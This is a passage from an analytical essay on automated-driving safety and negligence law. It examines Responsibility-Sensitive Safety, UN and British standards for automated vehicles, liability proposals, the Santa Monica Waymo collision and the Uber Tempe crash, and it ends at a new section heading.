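German traffic law already contains the idea behind the formula. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on automated driving, translates the rule as requiring drivers to generally leave enough room to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The law doesn't specify a distance, and the formula can produce one only after somebody decides how hard a vehicle that brakes "suddenly" is braking. The distances below are all for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with *a* equal to 2 m/s².

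| Response time | Own braking | Front car's hardest braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 78 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 86 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 50 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 117 m |

Mobileye compares its formula with the two-second rule that learner drivers use, which gives 50 metres at this speed. Depending on the parameters, RSS can require less than that or more than twice as much, and the proof is equally valid in every row.

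Setting the front car's maximum braking at 8 m/s² means deciding that a careful driver behind it need not prepare for 10. If the rear car keeps its 78-metre distance, the front car brakes at 10 m/s², and the rear car brakes no harder than the rule demands, the rear car will hit the stationary front car at about 28 km/h. In the model, the front driver is responsible, because a proper response forbids the front car to brake harder than the limit. This would be so even if the driver braked to save a child, though a court could easily disagree.

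Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in setting the braking limit assumed for the front car. A higher limit makes the model more sound, because fewer real drivers will exceed it, but it also makes the self-driving car drive more cautiously. With no limit, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. The researchers therefore want regulators to set the parameters, which determine what any driver may assume about others. The values could differ between robots and humans, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

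Until a regulator does so, the developer makes the choice, and the Hand formula is a reasonable way to examine it. Preparing for braking of 10 m/s² instead of 8 requires eight more metres of empty road in front of each car, which reduces road capacity and leads more drivers to cut in. The benefit depends on how often cars brake that hard and how bad the resulting collisions would be. A developer who had measured this could defend 8 much more easily than one who chose it because passengers disliked large gaps.

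The figure for the car's own braking is easier to judge because the developer controls the car. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 30 metres, but the car must then be able to brake that hard whenever the rule requires it, even with worn tyres and a full load.

### What later formalisations found

The 2017 proofs were written by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the basic definitions precisely enough for a theorem prover and found a few inconsistencies in the process. They also noted that the original assumes every car always has the exact speed of every other car, whereas real measurements arrive late. They knew of no automatic verification tool that could express the problem, so they published it as a challenge.

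*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives the model a cleaner logical form. Each rule pairs a condition that the car can check now, such as a gap larger than d, with a response that keeps the car safe if the response begins while the condition is true. The safety proof may assume that other road users behave responsibly, but the car's response must also be responsible so that others can rely on it. Hasuo proves that the following-distance rule is safe but argues only informally that its response is responsible, because the five principles have no exact definition.

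The same structure suits run-time assurance, where the monitor checks the condition and the backup carries out the response. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on this use. Engineers still need a separate rule and proof for each kind of driving situation, and Hasuo acknowledges that the number of situations is huge.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of the rules into a logic of obligations and permissions, leaving out rules 4 and 5 as too vague. They found rule 3 incomplete because it forbids drivers to take right of way but does not require anyone to give it, so everybody at a junction could wait for ever. An obvious way of writing the rule was even worse, because it would have given a car sliding helplessly through a wet junction a duty to make everyone else give way.

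Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious objection is that RSS permits a car to cause collisions between other vehicles, which they show under their formalisation of the rules. An RSS car checks its position against each other vehicle separately. This keeps the calculation fast and prevents contradictory instructions, but it also means the rules cover only collisions that involve the car itself. For example, a driver who keeps braking for no reason may force the car behind to brake and cause a third car to run into the second.

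The argument is a little harsh, because it assumes that anything the model doesn't address is permitted. But the omission would matter if a developer offered compliance with the model as a defence, since a driver's duty of care extends to the people in the third car.

### Ice, slopes and brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how real road conditions affect the formula. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, so the paper is partly an attempt to repair the model.

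The formula has no term for the road. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of each car's braking, which raises the gap in the first example from 78 to about 103 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip for turning and have less left for stopping. Brakes also weaken when they are hot or wet. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, for example if the front car brakes on a cleared track in the snow and the rear car's tyres are slightly to one side, on ice.

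The required gap depends heavily on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake. Koopman and colleagues calculate gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. If the front car can brake at up to 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) and the rear car at no less than 0.6 g, the gap is about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 metres. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be impractical on dry roads.

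They also found collisions that the formula doesn't prevent. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s is behind a truck doing 20 m/s, and both start to brake at the same moment, the car at 8 m/s² and the truck at 4 m/s². The car needs 56.25 metres to stop and the truck needs 50, so the formula requires a gap of only 6.25 metres. But after 2.5 seconds, when both are doing 10 m/s, the car would have gained 12.5 metres on the truck, so a car that started 10 metres behind would have hit it, even though that gap satisfies the formula.

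The 2017 proof excludes this case by assuming that the front vehicle has the stronger brakes. A developer who adjusted the parameters to suit each vehicle ahead could violate that assumption without noticing. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula to cover this case.

They handle ice and slopes by dividing the operating conditions into many small segments, such as flat dry motorway or steep road with possible ice. Each segment has its own limits and proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right segment. The car should switch to an ice segment in freezing temperatures after rain, even if no sensor has detected ice, and it could test its brakes from time to time.

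This is a sensible fix, and it would also give courts a clearer question. A judge can more easily decide whether a developer should have made a car slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather than whether the car should always leave a gap of 40 metres or 695.

### Errors in perception

RSS concerns decisions and takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. If the car in the first example overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance that is 6.5 metres too short. If it does not detect the front car at all, it never applies the formula.

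The authors' reply is redundancy. They propose three separately engineered sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system has a probability of at most p per hour of missing a danger, and the same for inventing one. The majority is then wrong with probability at most

6cp²,

where c is 1 if the systems fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. With p at one in 100,000 and c at 1, the result is six in ten billion, which meets the authors' target of one in a billion. Engineers could then test each system on something like 100,000 hours of recorded driving, compared with the billion hours they would need to test the whole system directly.

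The weak point is c. If fog or a low sun made joint failures a thousand times as common as independence implies, the limit would rise to 600 times the target. Test data would probably not reveal this, because any two systems would still fail together only about once in ten million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that cameras and radar fail for different reasons, and that in heavy fog the affected sensors would already have made the car slow down. Both are plausible engineering arguments, but they are not part of the theorem about following distance.

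### Pedestrians and things out of sight

The model applies similar definitions to pedestrians, with different parameters. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and a car must be able to stop at least half a metre from someone who is standing still. That figure assumes that the person takes half a second to respond and speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s². For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, although the same parameters produce only about 5. If the car entered the runner's path from beyond the safe distance and the runner did not stop, the runner is responsible under the model. A court would first consider the runner's age, since negligence law requires less care from a small child than from an adult.

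A car that allowed for a vehicle approaching at any speed from behind every building could never pull out of a side road. Under the model, the car may therefore assume that hidden vehicles stay within certain speeds, which someone has to set for each kind of place. It may also assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly enter its path. People drive this way on most streets, but outside a school this assumption would be a poor description of reasonable care unless the developer had set much stricter limits there.

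Koopman and colleagues' segments also help here. In their example, the car slows right down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may well run after the ball.

One case leaves nobody responsible. Suppose a driver swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, and the car behind, which had kept a safe distance from the driver, cannot avoid hitting it. The rules allowed the car behind to assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a proper distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that responsibility may be unclear here, but they accept this because always leaving enough room to stop for a hidden stationary car would mean keeping about 45 metres behind the car ahead at 30 m/s, even with very strong brakes. Motorway drivers often keep much less. An injured passenger in the stationary car could still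 sue, and a court would have to decide who was responsible.

### IEEE 2846 and present use

The idea of stating assumptions about other drivers has spread further than the formula. The engineering association IEEE issued standard 2846 in April 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that a developer must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users.

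Intel had a large part in the standard. Jack Weast of Intel chaired the working group for more than two years (IEEE, 2022). But Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo then became acting chair, and the group describes the standard as technology-neutral.

According to IEEE's *WG* page, which describes the working group's projects, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A 2024 guide covers how developers can find and validate values for the assumptions. IEEE approved an amendment in 2025 and lists no active projects for the group.

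Less is documented about the use of RSS in products. In 2019, Koopman and colleagues reported that Intel and Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet of fully automated cars. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposed a driver-assistance system that would keep human drivers out of dangerous situations, whereas existing systems brake only at the last moment. Mobileye still presents the five rules on its website and cites a 2019 Chinese industry standard based on RSS, but it does not name any car on sale that uses the model.

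Researchers continue to work with RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it and still explains it through the duty of care. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) gives RSS a more limited role, treating its distances as one possible way to measure safety and the safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, as a separate task.

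### Whether compliance shows reasonable care

Hasuo makes the strongest claim for the model's legal value. On this view, a vehicle that respects the five principles is not responsible for an accident, and proof that it followed the formal rules is strong evidence that it respected the principles. Manufacturers would then know the limits of their liability.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not bind courts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves write that the meaning of "being careful" follows social norms, which change over time and become clearer through court decisions. Their model divides responsibility only among road users, leaving out the people who designed and tested the car.

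If a car that followed the rules hits the car ahead, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have been false. Perhaps the front car braked harder than the assumed limit, the sensors misjudged its speed, or the rear car's brakes were too weak. Investigators therefore have a short list of things to check, but a court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the assumption that failed.

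Suppose a developer sets the response time at 0.3 seconds, a value that Hasuo cites as an example. At 25 m/s, RSS then requires the car to stay 50 metres behind the truck ahead, and it does. In heavy rain, the car's software takes 1 second to recognise that the truck is braking, and the car runs into it. With a response time of 1 second, RSS would have required 78 metres. The car complied with RSS as its developer had configured it. Whether the developer took reasonable care depends on how the 0.3-second value was chosen, for example whether anyone had measured response times in heavy rain.

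If a regulator had set the value, the developer would have a stronger case but could still lose. Evidence that the developer had worked through IEEE 2846 would also help, because it would show consideration of the risks other companies recognised. Without such support, a proof of compliance shows only that the car met its developer's own idea of enough care.

Breaking the formula does not prove carelessness either. At 30 m/s, the parameters of the first example require a gap of about 103 metres, and most motorway drivers would break that rule every day. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating difficult test scenarios, points out that RSS can overestimate the distance a car needs to avoid a collision. A claimant who showed that a car had been 20 metres too close by its own formula could fairly ask the developer's engineers why, but would still have to persuade the court that a reasonable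 developer would have kept the car further back.

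## The careful and competent driver as a test for machines

A developer that sets its own safe following distance also sets part of the standard by which others will judge its car. Legislators and regulators have therefore looked for a standard outside the company, and most have chosen a good human driver. Courts have judged human driving for more than a century, so many decisions already describe what care on the road involves. It is much less clear how to apply this standard to a machine that reacts faster than any person but may misread a cyclist's glance.

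### The British test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle to drive itself in Great Britain only if it passes a "self-driving test". The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to intervene. The Act defines this as travelling to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for town centres.

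A separate statement of safety principles has to explain what is acceptably safe. Its two aims under the Act are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they should make British roads safer. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles*, published on 17 June 2026, contains a draft with ten principles. For example, vehicles should predict hazards as well as respond to them, and should adapt their driving to the road and the weather.

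The draft sets the standard at the careful and competent driver and no higher. This is still above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Any human data that a company uses for comparison should come from comparable places and from unimpaired, attentive drivers who follow the rules.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures will be available only after the vehicle is on the road. Assessors will instead look at how the vehicle behaves. Courts also have to judge behaviour, so this approach suits them, but it leaves the standard about as vague for machines as it is for people.

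None of this is in operation yet. The official text of the Act still marked the relevant part as prospective in May 2026, and the transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

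UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. If the model driver could have avoided a collision in a simulated situation, the regulation treats the collision as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too.

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the first model responds to a car cutting in from the next lane. The model driver notices the other car once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds. The deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

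Suppose the car is closing on the other one at 10 m/s. It gains 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, and about 9.5 metres more before the two speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap was at least 21 metres when the other car began to drift across. Without the 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk, 17 metres would be enough. If the gap was 19 metres and an automated car hit the other one, it would pass only because the model allows those 0.4 seconds. The regulation does not explain where its values come from.

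The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, reacts to risk earlier than the first. It brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², while a risk is building, and harder, at up to 6 m/s², when a collision is imminent.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. They removed each human driver's evasive braking from the record and let the models respond instead. The first model generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

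The human drivers had avoided all 38 crashes. Leaving out events in which humans crashed can't have improved their results by much, because only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The volunteers were also ordinary drivers, although the researchers excluded events that involved distraction. The first model's worse performance is therefore a serious problem. A developer whose car only matched that model would have weak evidence of reasonable care, at least for cut-ins.

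### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Department for Transport had expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027. The draft the department quoted requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver".

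The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's own argument for safety than on a model driver. The manufacturer must write a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. It must also run a safety management system, let the authorities assess its test methods, and monitor and report on the vehicles' performance in service. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts depended more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests.

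This approach can cover many situations that no list of tests would include. However, it again does not define "competent and careful" numerically, and somebody has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough. In-service monitoring helps with that judgment because it can expose an assumption in the safety case that was reasonable before release but turned out to be false.

### The computer driver

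Approval rules decide which vehicles may use the road, but an injured person needs a rule about who pays. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". A claimant could then sue the manufacturer for negligent driving by its automated system, much as one would sue a careless human driver.

Widen and Koopman (2024) turn the idea into a draft statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*. A computer driver is negligent if it shows less care than expected of an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. Defendants can still raise the usual defenses, for example that the pedestrian was also careless. When a car hands control back to a person, the statute sets a period during which that person cannot share the blame, however slowly they take over.

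Under the proposal, the computer driver is a legal fiction, and the manufacturer pays any damages. This separates how the vehicle drove from how the engineers worked. An ordinary negligence claim against a developer is about the engineers' work and usually requires expensive expert testimony about software. Under the proposal, a video of the car driving through a red light might be enough evidence.

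English law already holds human drivers to a standard that does not depend on effort, so a learner who tries hard and still drives below it is negligent. Judging a machine the same way may seem harsh on a developer that did everything it reasonably could.

A verification result is mainly evidence about the engineers' work. Suppose a developer has proved that its planning software always leaves room to stop for any pedestrian the cameras detect, and the car hits a child who was in plain view. The proof is good evidence that the engineers took care over planning, and it suggests that the fault lay in perception. It doesn't show that the car drove carefully, because an attentive human would have seen the child. A developer that had proved nothing would still win if its car had driven as well as a careful person. Records from a runtime monitor are more useful for judging how the car drove, since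 they can show what it detected and when it braked.

The proposal would therefore make proofs less important in court but no less useful to developers, who would be liable for every careless manoeuvre that better verification could have prevented. No legislature had adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard by May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. California has taken a small step in that direction by letting police, since July 2026, send a manufacturer or operator a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule, without having to find out why.

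### A reasonable automated vehicle

In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) argue that an automated vehicle should be compared with a reasonable automated vehicle rather than a human driver. They argue that it may predict a high-speed collision better than a person could, and so deserve more blame for it. It may also be worse than a person at reading social cues, such as a cyclist trying to make eye contact before crossing.

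To define a standard for a type of driving event, such as a lane change, one expert builds a set of scenarios and a second expert checks that they are realistic and complete. The two revise the scenarios and the vehicle's behaviour until the second expert accepts the behaviour as reasonable. The results go into a library of standards. The Hand formula then compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss.

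The burden is the difference in cost between what the real vehicle planned to do and what a reasonable vehicle would have done. For the losses, Kraus and colleagues use average economic costs from the US National Safety Council: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for no injury.

In their first scenario, a speeding car on a quiet street meets a ball and then a child running after it. The car's own plan costs 9,000, and stopping abruptly costs 37,000, so the burden is 28,000. Three seconds before the accident, the chance of a death is 60% and the chance of a serious injury is 25%. The expected loss is

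0.6 × 1,869,000 + 0.25 × 162,000 + 0.15 × 7,100 = 1,162,965.

This is far more than 28,000, so the car should have stopped.

In the second scenario, the ball and the child are on a busy highway and the car is travelling below the speed limit. If the car stopped abruptly, the vehicle behind would hit it, which raises the cost from 36,000 to 1,914,000, a burden of 1,878,000. Two seconds before the accident, the chance of a death is 45% and the chance of a serious injury is 15%, for an expected loss of 868,190. The burden is larger than the expected loss, so it is acceptable for the car to carry on.

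Kraus and colleagues call the first accident foreseeable and the second unforeseeable. These names are odd, because a driver may clearly foresee a child's death but have no safe way to prevent it.

### How far the figures depend on the model

Kraus and colleagues chose a different moment for each scenario. They also give the chances of each outcome for the other seconds, so readers can calculate the expected loss for every choice.

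| Time before the accident | Expected loss, quiet street | Expected loss, highway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,869,000 | 1,869,000 |
| 2 seconds | 1,527,600 | 868,190 |
| 3 seconds | 1,162,965 | 379,480 |
| 4 seconds | 7,100 | 7,100 |
| **Burden** | **28,000** | **1,878,000** |

On the quiet street, the answer changes only at four seconds, before the car can predict the accident. On the highway, it never changes, whatever the probabilities, because the expected loss is 9,000 less than the burden even when the child's death is certain.

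The highway result therefore depends entirely on the cost of stopping. Kraus and colleagues do not break that cost down, but it is only 45,000 more than the cost of one death, so they appear to treat a fatal rear-end collision as practically certain. If the chance of that death were q, the burden would be roughly

9,000 + 1,869,000q,

which falls below 868,190 once q is less than 46%. Most rear-end collisions kill nobody. With q at 10%, the burden would be about 196,000, and the formula would require the car to stop.

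The formula also considers only an abrupt stop. A careful driver who saw a ball beside a highway might ease off and flash the hazard lights. If doing this three seconds before the accident prevented it, it would be worth doing at any cost below about 379,000. Kraus and colleagues rule out this moment because the ball might have come from the car in front, but this precaution costs so little that it can be justified without much certainty that there is a danger.

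The quiet-street result looks more robust, since the burden would have to be more than forty times larger to reverse it. But a 60% chance of a death is very high when the car has seen little more than a ball, and the figure seems to have been worked out backwards from an accident that happened. If only one ball in a hundred were followed by a child entering the car's path, the expected loss would be less than 19,000, below the burden of 28,000, and the formula would not require the car to stop. That would be wrong, because braking on an empty street takes a few seconds. The burden figure comes from the rewards and penalties in the car's software, so a developer that penalised delay heavily could make its own precautions look too burdensome.

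Kraus and colleagues present these scenarios as illustrations and list many of the difficulties themselves, including when to measure the probability and how to put rewards and losses on the same scale. The judgment at this stage is still subjective, but the formula moves it into the loss assigned to stopping and the choice of when to measure the probability, where a jury would find it harder to see.

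The objection to judging automated cars by a human standard is stronger than the proposed replacement, the "reasonable vehicle". If a car can brake in half the time a person needs, it would be strange to excuse it for reacting as slowly as a person. But experts would have to define what a reasonable vehicle does, and the people who know most about such vehicles often work for the companies that make them. Other road users also need to know what to expect. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) argue on grounds of fairness that one code of conduct should apply to both human and automated drivers. The best compromise is probably to treat the careful human driver as the minimum standard, as the British Act does, and to expect a car with better sensors to use them.

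### Santa Monica, January 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety board, describes a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. The girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries.

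Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car's quick reaction mattered, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

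Koopman replies in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the panic stop by driving differently amid the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. Missy Cummings, a former government safety adviser, asked Waymo to release the video. NHTSA, the federal regulator, is also looking beyond the braking. It opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

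Waymo's comparison leaves this question open because the model driver starts in "this same situation", which presumably includes the same speed. A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. For a given braking force and distance, the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds stays the same. The car went from 17 to 6 mph, so if it had begun braking at the same point from any speed below

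√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph,

it would have stopped before reaching her. The limit 40 feet earlier had been 15. For the model human, the same calculation gives 9.6 mph. Both thresholds are slightly too low, since a slower driver also covers less ground before braking.

The calculation shows that Waymo tested its car against an attentive driver and Koopman against a careful one, and the choice could decide a negligence case. It does not prove that the car was going too fast. The car was well below the limit, and many good drivers would have done 17 mph there. The first driver model in Regulation 157 has the same limitation as Waymo's comparison, because it does nothing until the threat appears. The British draft is closer to Koopman's view because it includes a principle about predicting hazards. The safety board had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March.

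### Average safety and one careless manoeuvre

Waymo's average safety record is very good. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. It also cites a study covering 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury.

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) explain why comparisons with the average human driver need care. Human driving includes trips in snow and trips by drunk drivers, and the average car is about twelve years old. The type of road alone can change the death rate by a factor of five. People may also credit the computer driver with an improvement that comes from a new car's automatic emergency braking. Deaths are too rare for early conclusions. At the US rate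 Koopman and Widen cite, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would on average have caused less than one death in 56.7 million miles.

Their more important argument applies even if the average is right. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but every person it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, and all the remaining ones happen because cars roll through stop signs. Few people would accept either fleet without demanding a repair. A milder version of the first example has since come before the regulator, which opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

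A good average safety record is not a defence to a claim about one careless manoeuvre. A bus driver who runs a red light and injures somebody is negligent even after thirty years of safe driving, and that record does not reduce the victim's claim. Similarly, the British Act allows the transport secretary to suspend a vehicle's authorisation over a single traffic infraction.

As with collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, the average helps show that the engineers acted reasonably in releasing the system. It may also explain why they left a known fault in place, for example if the only available fix would have caused more crashes elsewhere. It helps much less if they could have fixed the fault cheaply and kept the benefits.

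A fleet that drives more carefully than people do should face fewer claims per mile, so making companies pay for every careless manoeuvre may not discourage them from putting safer cars on the road. If Waymo's figures hold up, it would pay much less under a rule that treated its cars like human drivers than the drivers it replaces.

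## Three road crashes where a safeguard was missing or switched off

Unlike the Waymo car in Santa Monica, the vehicles in three earlier crashes each had a person at the wheel, who did not brake in time. In each crash, a device that might have stopped the vehicle was absent, was switched off or did not act. A company in that position will naturally blame the driver. The injured side has to show that the company should have provided a better safeguard, and that this safeguard would probably have made a difference even with a careless driver.

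### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

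| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
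| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software could infer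 that they were doing so only from their movement, and the label "pedestrian" would have helped only if it had lasted.

The contract that Yang and Wang later tested as a monitor would not have caught this, because it covered only objects that the network had classified as pedestrians. A simpler rule might have caught it, such as one that slows the car when the network keeps changing its label for an object near the car's lane.

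Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, took no action for the next second. Uber had programmed this delay for emergencies, which it defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber said it had been worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

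The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of each choice. When the delay began, she was about 22 metres ahead. Stopping within that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s², and police tests found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph if the brakes had reached that level at once. But the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. With both limits and no delay, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. A claimant who complained only about the one-second delay would therefore have had a weak case on causation. With no delay and the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

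### A human fallback

The design relied on a human operator as its fallback, but she was watching a show that streamed on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, and her last long glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

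Engineers who follow ASTM F3269 need evidence that a backup will work before they rely on it. Uber had evidence suggesting that its backup, the human operator, was unreliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, even though its managers seldom looked at the videos recorded inside the cars. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Research on automation has consistently found that people are very bad at watching for rare failures, and that they do this less well as the system improves.

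Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Its operator training covered them, operators encountered them routinely, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. A claimant would have needed little more evidence to prove foreseeability.

### The Volvo brakes that Uber disabled

The car had left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both shut down whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

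Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even when the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo produced these results for its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Volvo also specified that the system could deal with pedestrians only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster. But when the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the situation on a closed track, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Together these results are strong evidence that the brakes would probably have prevented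 the death.

Uber later solved the technical problems that had led it to switch off the automatic braking. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority. American courts generally don't admit a later repair as proof of carelessness, but they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that. Uber could still have argued that a test programme should not have to wait for such work, but the argument would have been stronger if Uber had kept the second operator in the meantime.

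No court ruled on these questions. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020; the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Federal law would also have barred the use of NTSB's report in a damages suit over the crash.

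### A safety system sold as an option

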